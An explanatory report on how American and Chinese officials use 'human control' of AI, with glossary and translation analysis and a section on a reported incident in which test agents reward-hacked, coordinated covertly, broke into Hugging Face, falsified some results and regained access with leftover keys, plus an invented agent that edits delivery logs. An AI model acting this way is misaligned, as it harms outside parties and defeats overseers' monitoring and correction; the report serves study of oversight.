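# What "human control" over AI means in American and Chinese diplomatic language

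## Three things "human control" can mean

On 19 November 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China, and discussed artificial intelligence (AI), among other topics. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reported Xi as saying that the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", and did not mention military decisions.

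Both accounts may be accurate, because politicians, soldiers and engineers use "human control" to mean different things. An engineer usually means that an AI system does what its makers intend and that they can stop it when it does not. In military use, it means that a person, never a machine, decides to open fire. A government may also mean its own authority over which AI services reach the public and what they produce.

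The difference matters in practice because Washington and Beijing have begun to negotiate about AI. Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen was their third of the year, after Beijing in May and Washington in September, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and a fourth should follow in Miami in December. In September they agreed to create a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents, as the Brazilian magazine Veja reported in *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", or SI, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Trump administration uses that term for all AI, while technical writers reserve it for AI that far exceeds human ability.

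### Who controls what, and when

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that people who write at length about losing control of AI seldom first establish what control is. The paper defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It adds that control is relative, since one group may have it while another has lost it, and a person may lose it over a detail but keep it over what matters. A sentence such as "AI must stay under human control" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which humans control what. It also helps if a diplomatic promise states when the control operates and what would count as its failure.

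| Meaning | Who controls | Object of control | Moment | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical control | Developers and operators of an AI system | The system's behaviour | Throughout: in training, in testing and while the system runs | The system departs from what they intend, or they cannot monitor, correct or stop it |
| Military human control | A commander or operator in the armed forces | A decision to use force | Before the attack | Force follows from a machine's output without a real human decision |
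| Regulatory control | The state, through its regulators | Which AI services may operate and what they may produce | Before launch, and afterwards through inspection and penalties | A service operates without permission, or produces what the rules forbid |

Technical control depends on **alignment**, the match between an AI system's behaviour and what its developers and users intend. A system can be misaligned without being broken or hostile, because its training may have rewarded something close to the intended goal, which the system then competently pursues instead. Misalignment has become a more pressing problem with **AI agents**, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Veja reported that by the time of the Shenzhen meeting, agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had broken into an Australian government portal and several American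 government pages.

No single method ensures technical control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of research on general-purpose AI, covers training methods, content filters, monitoring and human oversight. It concludes that such safeguards do not reliably prevent harmful behaviour in all contexts. Developers may need to combine several of them.

**Loss of control** is the extreme case, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system, but definitions vary in strictness. The Safety Report reserves the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control where regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this wording because it confines the term to catastrophic risks. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) sets a lower threshold,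 requiring only that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer what the system does. If an agent broke into a government website and its developer shut it down the same afternoon, the incident would not meet the strict definition but might well meet the looser one. Two governments could therefore both promise to prevent loss of control and still disagree about whether it had happened.

The same paper describes two forms of loss of control, active and passive. In the active form, the system circumvents or opposes human oversight. In the passive form, people hand over important decisions, out of trust or competitive pressure, until the decisions are too complex or opaque for anyone to check. The passive form doesn't require the system to disobey, and it could happen in an army as easily as in a company.

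Military human control concerns decisions about the use of force. The usual shorthand is **human in the loop**, meaning that a machine cannot act until a person approves. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, applied the shorthand to the Shenzhen understanding and pointed out that neither side had explained how it would work. This is a serious gap because a person can approve a decision without having real control over it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless clear limits set which decisions remain with humans. Chin and colleagues describe control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. In their terms, such a commander still decides, and signs the order, but has handed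 the sensing to the machine, which supplies what he knows of the battlefield.

The state exercises regulatory control, which covers more than how any one system behaves. Some of it is meant to secure technical control. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, sets safety requirements for general-purpose models, and its supporting code of practice asks the makers of the most advanced ones to evaluate them and report serious incidents. But a state can also decide who may offer a chatbot to the public and which subjects it must avoid. A regulator may block a chatbot for its political answers even if it obeys its makers, which does nothing for technical control.

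### One system, three users

An invented case shows how the meanings differ. A software firm sells an AI agent called Waybill that plans deliveries. It books lorries, rewrites timetables and answers questions about where things are.

A supermarket chain buys Waybill, an AI agent, and instructs it to reduce late deliveries. Waybill has access to the log of arrival times and starts editing it, so late deliveries disappear from the record while the shelves stay empty. This is misalignment. The chain's technical control now depends on whether anybody notices and whether the staff can then correct the agent or switch it off. The case involves no weapons, and no regulator has an interest in it.

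An army buys the same product to supply its front line. Waybill calculates that a convoy can get through only if artillery first destroys an enemy post on a ridge. If the software can send the request for that strike straight to the guns, the army has given up military human control, even if its generals wanted the ridge shelled. In that case technical control is intact, because the system did what its operators intended. The army could instead put a human in the loop by requiring a major to approve each request. But at forty requests an hour he has ninety seconds for each, and when he is tired he may approve them all.

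The transport ministry then puts Waybill on a public website, where people can ask why the petrol has not arrived. A regulator decides whether the site may open and whether it may discuss fuel shortages. If Waybill gives a correct and helpful answer on a subject the regulator has forbidden, regulatory control has failed even though the software has not malfunctioned.

The meanings are separate, but a failure in one system can affect another. Suppose the army's copy also edits its records, and the major approves a strike because of a false convoy report. The army has kept its promise, since a human made the decision, but the promise was worth little because the major relied on technical control that had already failed. This is the main objection to treating military human control as sufficient by itself. Technical control can also exist without military human control. An army with perfectly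 aligned software could let it make every decision to fire, and a critic who thinks that only a person may answer for a killing would object however well the software performed.

### What kind of text, and who stands behind it

Governments publish their positions in several forms, and the form decides how much weight the words "human control" can bear.

A **joint statement** is a single text that governments have agreed and published. Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, produced one in Shenzhen on the day of the Trump-Xi meeting. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) compares the versions put out by the White House and the two foreign ministries and finds that the key difference is the order of the leaders and countries in the preamble. A text is joint because its versions nearly match, so no side can later claim that another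 invented a sentence. The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points, on reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies, the International Criminal Court and nuclear war, and none of them mentions AI.

Even agreed wording may not oblige anyone to do much. Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). A joint statement is usually a political commitment without the legal force of a treaty. It is useful because each government can quote the settled wording back at the other.

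A **readout** is one government's own account of a meeting, which the other side has not agreed to. Xinhua's report of the Trump-Xi meeting, for example, gives Xi's remarks at length and a few of Trump's, including that the United States does not support "Taiwan independence". A readout is good evidence of what the issuing government wants on record but weaker evidence of what the other leader said, and it does not commit that leader to anything. Two readouts of one meeting can differ widely in emphasis without either being false. After the May summit in Beijing, the Greek newspaper To Vima reported, the White House presented the day as a businesslike trade reset, while the Chinese statement presented it as the start of a multiyear framework of "strategic stability".

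The White House often uses a **fact sheet**, a list of results that it issues on its own authority. It published *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) after the May summit and *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) after the September one. The May text contains sentences such as "President Trump and President Xi agreed that…", which read like a joint statement but are still one government's claim. Taiwan reportedly took up a good part of the private talks, yet the fact sheet does not mention it, as The Federal noted in *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit highlights trade deals*. A subject's absence from a fact sheet is therefore poor evidence that the leaders did not discuss it.

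An **official's remark in an interview** carries the least weight, because nobody on the other side has approved the words and the speaker may not have chosen them carefully. Speaking to the television channel CNBC, Bessent moved in one sentence from "any military decisions" to "major military actions", which are very different promises, and VOA reported that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. His remark still shows how a senior member of the American government understood the conversation. He travelled with Trump and is the lead American official on relations with China, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But the remark does not bind Beijing, and Washington could restate it more narrowly the following week.

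### No meaning belongs to one country

American statements from a single week concerned both regulatory and technical control of AI, so the two November accounts don't establish that Americans mean weapons when they talk about human control while the Chinese mean something broader, perhaps the authority of the state. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, VOA reported, Trump opposed "anything to control or stifle" super intelligence, using "control" to mean regulation. Yet Mint, citing Fox News, reported him as saying that he and Xi both want regulations. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, raised a worry about technical control in an essay published on 22 November, in which he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a vastly more capable superintelligence. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called on Congress to rein in the leading AI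 laboratories, which would require regulatory control.

Democracies also regulate AI, and some Chinese AI policy is advice on managing risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists new legal requirements in the European Union, South Korea and California, and describes China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 as non-binding guidance. China also has binding rules on AI services, so these examples do not show that it regulates less.

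Xi's sentence in Shenzhen does not support a sharp contrast either. He paired human control with guarding against "safety risks", which brings it closest to technical control, but his wording does not exclude an officer's decision to fire or a regulator's decision to close a website. The two governments therefore probably differ only in how much they emphasize each meaning in different kinds of text and before different audiences.

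## The English and Chinese words for control

The English wording of Xi's sentence in Shenzhen, which the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (2026) also carried, matches the formula 始终处于人类控制之下 (shizhong chuyu renlei kongzhi zhixia), which Chinese officials have used since at least 2021. It literally means "from beginning to end situated beneath humankind's control". The controller is renlei (人类), humankind as a whole, so the phrase does not specify a programmer, an officer or an official. The English "human control" is just as vague, since "human" can refer to one person or to the species.

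Chinese policy texts use related words alongside the formula, and translators render several of them as "control." Many of the examples here come from the ethical norms for AI that a government expert committee published in September 2021 and the Global AI Governance Initiative that the foreign ministry published in October 2023.

### Seven Chinese words

| Word | Literal sense | Usual official English | Implied controller |
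|---|---|---|---|
| kongzhi (控制) | hold and restrain | control | Anyone, so the sentence has to say who |
| kekong (可控) | can + control | controllable | Unstated; often a developer, operator or service provider |
| guankong (管控) | manage + control | control, management | Whoever has authority over a risk, such as a state or a company |
| jianguan (监管) | supervise + manage | regulation | Usually a state authority |
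| shikong (失控) | lose + control | loss of control | Whoever had control before |
| duiqi (对齐) | line up evenly | alignment | Developers, who fit the system to a chosen standard |
| anquan (安全) | free from danger | safety or security | Unstated; whoever has the duty to protect |

Kongzhi ("control") is the general word, and the controller need not be human. *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), a glossary from the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has an entry for "autonomous control", in which a machine senses, decides and acts without human intervention. The formula therefore needs the word renlei ("human"). CISS's later *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) adds that control requires accurately evaluating a thing and correcting the process, which is similar to the loop of sensing,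 deciding and intervening that Chin and colleagues describe in English.

The word kekong does not specify who is in control. The 2024 glossary equates it with "human control" and defines it as building human judgment into AI from research to use, so that people can direct, supervise, suspend or end what a system does. That is mainly technical control. But the 2025 glossary also describes filters that ensure the "controllability, compliance, and safety" of generated content. Kekong covers both the technical control such a filter provides when it blocks an attack on the system and the regulatory control it provides when it blocks a subject the state forbids.

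Guankong suggests somebody with authority over a danger. *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (卢, 2026), a Chinese state television report on the two countries and AI, applies it to Cold War nuclear weapons. The 2021 norms apply it to ethical risks and to product quality, which the supplier controls. Jianguan more strongly suggests the state, as in the "regulatory system" for the ethics of science and technology that the 2023 initiative proposes. A similar word, jiandu (监督), means supervision by anyone entitled to check, and is closer to English "oversight".

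Shikong covers much more than an AI system that doesn't follow instructions. The television report uses it for a military crisis that might escalate out of control, after an American analyst's chatbot misidentified a merchant ship's cargo. The 2025 glossary, drawing on China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, also applies it to extremists who learn from an AI system how to make chemical or nuclear weapons. The system may have done exactly what its user asked, but the state has failed to control dangerous knowledge. English writers would normally call this misuse. When the Chinese defence ministry called in March 2026 for military AI to avoid shikong, the English heading in Tencent News' *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控* was "Technological Runaway".

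AI researchers translate "alignment" as duiqi, an ordinary word for lining things up. Framework 2.0 includes "value alignment" (价值对齐) among its safeguards, though the phrase does not specify whose values count. Translation can also create or hide a reference to alignment. The English version of the 2023 initiative urges countries to "align AI development with humanity's common values", but the Chinese verb is fuhe (符合), to conform to, which has no special technical sense. Where the English text of the 2025 glossary has "objective-function misalignment", the Chinese has shipei (失配), a mismatch, so a search for duiqi alone would miss a passage about an agent that departs from its intended goal.

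The Chinese word anquan means both "safety" and "security". Article 20 of the 2021 norms forbids the use of AI to endanger national security, public safety or workplace safety, and the Chinese text uses anquan for all three. The English version of the 2023 initiative translates shehui anquan, the safety of society, as "social security", which an English reader might take to mean pensions.

### Four English words

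American military usage gives "control" a narrower sense than most diplomats would expect. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), written by American experts, defines command as the authority to tell someone what to do and control as the act of telling them. Staff or computer systems may exercise control for a commander without holding that authority themselves. Outside the armed forces, the plural "controls" usually implies that a government imposes them, as in export controls. The 2025 Tsinghua glossary follows this usage when it translates guanli (管理), the ordinary word for management, as "controls" on how people use AI.

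The Brookings glossary quotes the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, which requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Judgment is a person's reasoning, and it does not guarantee control over the weapon, since an officer may think carefully before launching one that nobody can recall. The word "appropriate" also leaves open how much judgment is enough.

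"Oversight" implies an overseer who checks someone else's work. To engineers, it means a person watching an AI system, which is a form of technical control. In American politics, it often means a congressional committee watching a company or agency, which is closer to regulatory control.

"Guardrails" suggests limits built in advance by someone who may be absent when they take effect. In engineering, guardrails are filters and limits around a model. The Chinese term, anquan hulan (安全护栏), has this sense in the 2025 glossary, which describes rules and classifiers that inspect a model's inputs and outputs. Politicians also use "guardrails" for laws, and for limits that rival states set on their competition. A call for guardrails on AI therefore leaves unclear whether a company or a legislature should build them.

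### The formula since 2021

*《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021), the Chinese text of the norms from China's Ministry of Science and Technology, includes a clause about users headed kekong kexin (可控可信), or "controllable and trustworthy." Under this clause, people must keep the power to decide for themselves, and they may refuse an AI service, leave an interaction or halt the system at any time. The clause ends by requiring that AI stay under human control. The implied controller is first of all the person using the product.

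*Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the formula faithfully but makes one right slightly stronger. It uses "terminate" for the Chinese verb zhongzhi (中止), which means to suspend or break off. CSET also notes that the norms don't specify enforcement or punishments.

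Press reports gave the same text other meanings. Global Government Forum's *China unveils AI ethics code* (2021) quoted it as promising "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate on autonomous weapons, although the Chinese clause has no word for "meaningful". The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI gets ethical guidelines for the first time* connected the guidelines with Beijing's effort to rein in large technology companies, a form of regulatory control. The clause itself appears among the rights of users, though the newspaper's reading may well describe the politics of the time.

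The formula then spread to other fields. A Chinese working paper of July 2022, summarised in the 2024 Tsinghua glossary, described lethal autonomous weapons as acceptable only if they always remained under human control and people could intervene at any time. A year later China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, stressed human control of AI systems in the Security Council, according to the summary in AGORA's *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (2023). The initiative of October 2023 gave developers the task of ensuring human control, and Zhang asked the UN to circulate it as a General Assembly document (*Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023).

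Framework 2.0 applied the formula to the most extreme risk, an AI that might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humanity for control. It calls for technical safeguards, value alignment and cooperation in governance to keep AI under human control. This text shows that loss of control is a Chinese concern as well as an American one, and that Chinese officials do not use "control" to mean only censorship. By November 2026 the grammar had changed again. In Xi's sentence, China and the United States should communicate and ensure human control, and companies are not mentioned.

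The state television report also uses the same two words, renlei kongzhi, in its Chinese wording of the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, where people control the decision to use them. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at Tsinghua CISS, describes that understanding more broadly in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), as a principle that nuclear weapons are "always under human control". He takes "always" from the general formula and changes control over the decision to control over the weapons, which could include guarding and maintaining them.

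### One sentence in two languages

In the Chinese text of the 2023 initiative, *全球人工智能治理倡议*, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, research and development bodies are to continually improve how well people can explain and predict AI, and make data more truthful and accurate. They are also to ensure that AI is always under human control and to create trustworthy technology that can be audited, supervised and traced.

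The official English version of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, keeps the same subject, "R&D entities", and the same formula. It adds "should", which the Chinese does not need because the whole list follows the words "we propose". It drops "continually", so an open-ended duty reads a little more like a single improvement. The largest shift is from kejiandu (可监督), open to supervision, to "monitored", which may not imply the power to order corrections that supervision usually includes. Both versions put technical control first and require the developer to deliver it.

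The English differs more from the Chinese in a sentence on selling AI abroad. In the Chinese, providers should respect other countries' sovereignty, strictly obey their laws and accept their legal jurisdiction (接受他国法律管辖). The English omits the third duty, perhaps because a translator thought that obeying the law covered it. But a foreign company can promise to follow a country's rules and still dispute the authority of its courts, so the missing clause is the one that most clearly protects the host state's regulatory control. An American official who read only the English would have seen a milder claim.

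### Parallel glossaries

Scholars in both countries noticed the problem before their governments resumed talks on AI. Since 2019, Brookings and Tsinghua CISS have run a "Track II" dialogue on AI and national security, in which experts meet unofficially and do not negotiate for their governments. The two teams decided to write parallel glossaries and published the first pair in August 2024. At a meeting in Munich in February 2025, they proposed 20 terms for AI risks and exchanged definitions of nine, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Brookings added one more term in January 2026. It was probably "loss of control", because the Tsinghua centre published its own entry on shikong the same day.

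On several points the two sides differ only in wording. The Brookings entry for "governability" requires that people can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The Tsinghua entry for "controllability" requires that people can suspend or end a system's behaviour. A joint statement could use either word without changing much of what anyone had to do. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both security and safety, so the change from "more secure" in the 2023 initiative to "safety" at the head of the same list in the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) does not by itself show a new Chinese policy. Tsinghua found no established definition of AI loss of control in Chinese literature, and Chin and colleagues make much the same complaint about writing in English.

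The Brookings and Tsinghua glossaries also define loss of control differently. For Brookings, it means that people cannot direct or oversee an AI system, and misalignment is one possible cause. Under the Tsinghua definition, control is lost if people cannot effectively supervise and intervene, or if the system does not run according to the goals people intended. Misalignment therefore counts as loss of control even if people can still switch the system off, a case that the Brookings definition probably excludes. In a crisis, officials who relied on different glossaries could disagree about what belonged in the new channel for AI incidents.

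In the Tsinghua entry, the military lawyer Li Qiang also suggests borrowing two tests that international law uses to decide when a state controls an armed group. "Overall control" requires the state to support the group and help organise or plan its military actions. "Effective control" requires proof that the state gave direct orders for the particular act. By analogy, a developer that trains an agent and organises its work might have overall control, but would lack effective control over a break-in that nobody ordered. The tests could help assign blame after an incident, but they are less useful for finding out whether anybody could have stopped the agent, which is the point of technical control.

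The Tsinghua and Brookings definitions of "meaningful human control" differ in how much they require. The Tsinghua team describes it as a scholars' concept, not an official military term, and takes it to mean that a person confirms the critical steps, such as verifying the target and approving the strike. The Brookings definition also requires informed decisions, enough information to judge whether the attack is lawful, a tested weapon and trained operators. An officer who approves strikes without reading the files could therefore satisfy the Tsinghua wording, at least on its face, but not the Brookings definition.

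The glossaries have no official force, and Brookings says government policy will supersede its definitions. They also predate Washington's switch to "super intelligence", which left the two governments without a shared name even for the technology to be controlled. Sun would like to extend the nuclear principle to other strategic systems, but he writes that the principle's "definition and scope" still need discussion, perhaps first among the same unofficial experts.

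## Control as a property of the AI system

Whichever word diplomats settle on, technical control depends on how companies train AI systems and what they do when one misbehaves. Technical control failed in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August: OpenAI's technical report on the causes and the company's response, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked on its investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

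### How training produces the wrong behaviour

Much of an AI agent's behaviour comes from reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the developer adjusts the model to make behaviour that earned a high score more likely. The developer wants the task done properly, but the grader can measure only a sign of that, such as whether a program gives the right output. If the model finds a way to produce that sign without doing the task properly, training reinforces that behaviour too. Researchers call this **reward hacking**.

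OpenAI gave examples from the training of the models involved. In one task, an agent had to recreate software that it could not see, though it could send inputs to the original and compare the results. The agent found a weakness that let it reach the original, copied it into its answer and earned a reward. Another agent had to give a post on a test social media site a particular update time, but the site had no function for setting it. The agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine, changed the time from there and also earned a reward.

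OpenAI identified such cases by reviewing the agents' **chain of thought**, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Cheating rose over the training runs that contributed to the incident, and in one of those runs the agents also increasingly probed the computer systems around them. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official tool, but in rare cases agents learned to leave each other notes in places not meant for messages. The overall rate of these unauthorised messages stayed roughly level during one run, but the more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should have kept apart, rose sharply.

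Developers can't penalise every shortcut, because customers often want an agent to find one. Faulty tasks add to the problem, because an agent rewarded for working around a missing tool learns to look for workarounds. OpenAI tries to repair these tasks, but at the scale of its training it cannot ensure that every task has a proper solution.

This explanation of the cause comes from OpenAI. METR agreed with the company to examine what the agents did in July and why, but did not examine how training had shaped them. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR has documented dozens of other incidents of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies.

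### What the agents did in July

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well an AI model can attack flawed software. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", as proof that the attack had worked. METR found the instructions clear that an agent using any other route would fail. OpenAI ran the test in a closed environment without direct internet access. It had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking to measure the models' full ability. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

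Many of the tasks had no solution. METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's developers that 30 to 40% of the programs cannot be attacked through the specified flaw. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to start probing its surroundings.

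From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which it intended to work in isolation. On 8 July some of them began to leave messages in a shared internal service that supplied software packages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had used it as an improvised message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt 2026), a summary by one of the three investigators, reports that within four hours the agents had a way to cheat on any task.

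The cheat would have worked immediately, because OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag. But the agents assumed in their written reasoning that the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained the wrong way, so they spent days looking for ways to make a cheat look honest. To gather clues for the others, some agents took risks that would probably ruin their own tasks.

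The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the message board. The next day agents combined such credentials with flaws in the company's systems to break in, and about 700 agents eventually took part. OpenAI reported that they ran code on 41 of the server workers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Early on 12 July many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment, for reasons that METR could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

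OpenAI and METR describe the agents' motive differently. OpenAI wrote that the agents were trying to find the solutions online. METR concluded that most wanted to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, this was the main motive for about 60, while about 30 mainly sought solutions or records of other agents' attempts. METR didn't have time to check these classifications closely. If METR is right, hiding the answers better would not have solved the problem, because most of the agents were trying to trick the scorer.

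METR's evidence weighs against a July report in Fortune (2026) that the models might not have considered their actions cheating. One agent wrote: "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." In a sample of transcripts, METR found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of its task. A search of all the roughly 1,300 transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and METR found no attempt to do so.

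These figures have limits. METR worked on OpenAI's premises for only six days and used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse most of the transcripts. It warned that this model might have described the agents too charitably. METR took no payment but accepted computing credits worth about $400,000, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from its report. METR said the removals left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

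### Why human approval did not prevent it

People had approved the test, and OpenAI approved its restart on 7 July, after agents had already compromised the package service once. But these approvals covered only the test's purpose and instructions. Each agent then chose its own methods, sometimes over several days, including methods that the instructions ruled out. A human in the loop who approves only the start of a task controls whether it begins, but technical control depends on what happens afterwards.

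The people involved also made their decisions with incomplete information, as OpenAI's chronology shows.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| May | During training, left each other notes in the package service and reached the internet | Around 26 May an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over the service during an ExploitGym run | Responders followed an alert to the run and its message board; on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it |
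| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Responders found the compromise, took the service offline and restricted access; cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Built a new message board and broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the break-in |
| 16–17 July | Kept some access to OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion; OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
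| 19–20 July | Gained much wider access to OpenAI's systems | An alert led to an investigation, which connected OpenAI's agents to the intrusion; OpenAI blocked the test |
| 25 July | | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. The June episode is the most telling, because people had linked the strange activity to a particular test and could have stopped it. When OpenAI repaired the service in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting incidents still didn't understand the significance of the message board, so whoever approved the restart may not have known what they were restarting.

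Requiring a person to approve every action wouldn't have been practical either. Even after the event, with nobody waiting for an answer, METR had to delegate most of its reading to AI agents. OpenAI offers its customers a narrower check, in which a second model reviews any action that needs special permission, then blocks it or asks the user. This reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions when OpenAI ran it on a sample of the July transcripts. But the user sees only what the reviewing model passes on.

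The agents even sought approval from one another. One proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to request access and asked the other agents on the message board for consent. Another vetoed the idea because it amounted to manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped it. The veto prevented one kind of harm, but no human was involved, and agents on the same board continued the attack.

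### What monitoring, correction and shutdown require

Monitoring has to cover the places where an AI system can do harm, including those that customers never see. Before July, OpenAI checked chains of thought mainly in its own staff's coding work and less in research and testing. It now aims to monitor models wherever they can use tools, and to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it had already studied the break-in when it made that claim. A warning also achieves little if the person who receives it sees no reason to act, as happened in June.

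A monitor also needs records that the agent cannot alter. METR found that agents had falsified some of the recorded results in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases it found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out better-hidden ones. The agents discussed their plans openly in their chains of thought, perhaps partly because OpenAI tries not to train its models on that reasoning. If developers began to reward innocent-looking reasoning, they might lose one of their best sources of evidence.

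Correcting an AI system must change its behaviour as well as its surroundings. On 6 July OpenAI replaced the package service, which erased the agents' messages, but by 8 July agents had built a new message board. OpenAI pointed out that it had trained these agents while earlier agents were using the first board. The company now plans to add graders that penalise unsafe methods during training and to set thresholds for interrupting a training run.

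OpenAI also found in preliminary experiments that the model's tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of its earlier level when the model ran with the instructions and software customers receive. This result comes from the same ExploitGym test, so it can't show how the model would behave on other tasks.

To shut down an AI system, the developer must find every running copy and anything the copies have left behind. On 23 July, OpenAI believed it had stopped all work with the research model's family, but on 29 July it found another version still in use. On 19 July, agents based on a different internal model found security keys that earlier agents had left and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI is developing a tool that can stop tests across the company, and a system that would end a test automatically if staff don't respond to an alert.

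OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reported that the company had concluded that alignment failed as much as security did. OpenAI regained control, so the incident was not a loss of control in the International AI Safety Report's strict sense. It comes much closer to the looser definition, because for almost two weeks the company neither predicted nor steered what its agents were doing. Under the Tsinghua definition, the agents' departure from the intended goal would be enough to count as a loss of control.

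### Technical control in American and Chinese policy

The Trump administration used this meaning in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model produces a particular output. The plan proposed a research programme on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), AI control and resistance to attack. The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, would lead the work together with the National Science Foundation and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models for risks to national security. The administration wanted technical control partly because unpredictable AI is difficult to use in defence.

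China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, covers the same problem. It has a passage on an AI that competes with humanity for control, and it includes preventing loss of control among its general principles. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which also regulates what online services may publish, guided the drafting. One Chinese authority therefore deals with both technical and regulatory control, and its documents can shift between the two without marking the change.

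Scientists were more explicit than either government. In Shanghai in July 2025, Chinese and Western researchers, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, issued a statement on the alignment and human control of advanced AI. They warned that some systems had already shown a tendency to undermine their creators' safety measures. They asked for safety assurances from developers, international limits that countries could verify, and more research on building safe systems. The statement called for "alignment" and "human control" together, which makes its meaning much clearer than that of the diplomatic formula. But it did not commit either government.

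Ministers have begun to mention technical control, though unevenly. In AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*, Bessent described the protocol planned at the May summit in terms of misuse, as a way to keep criminals and terrorists from exploiting powerful models. By early October he was also talking about technical control. He told Axios that talks with China had covered AI agents outside human control, as well as cyber and biological threats from non-state groups, according to the Arabic-language news site Elbalad. The Hugging Face incident, which happened between the two interviews, may have contributed to the change, as may public warnings from the heads of AI companies in September.

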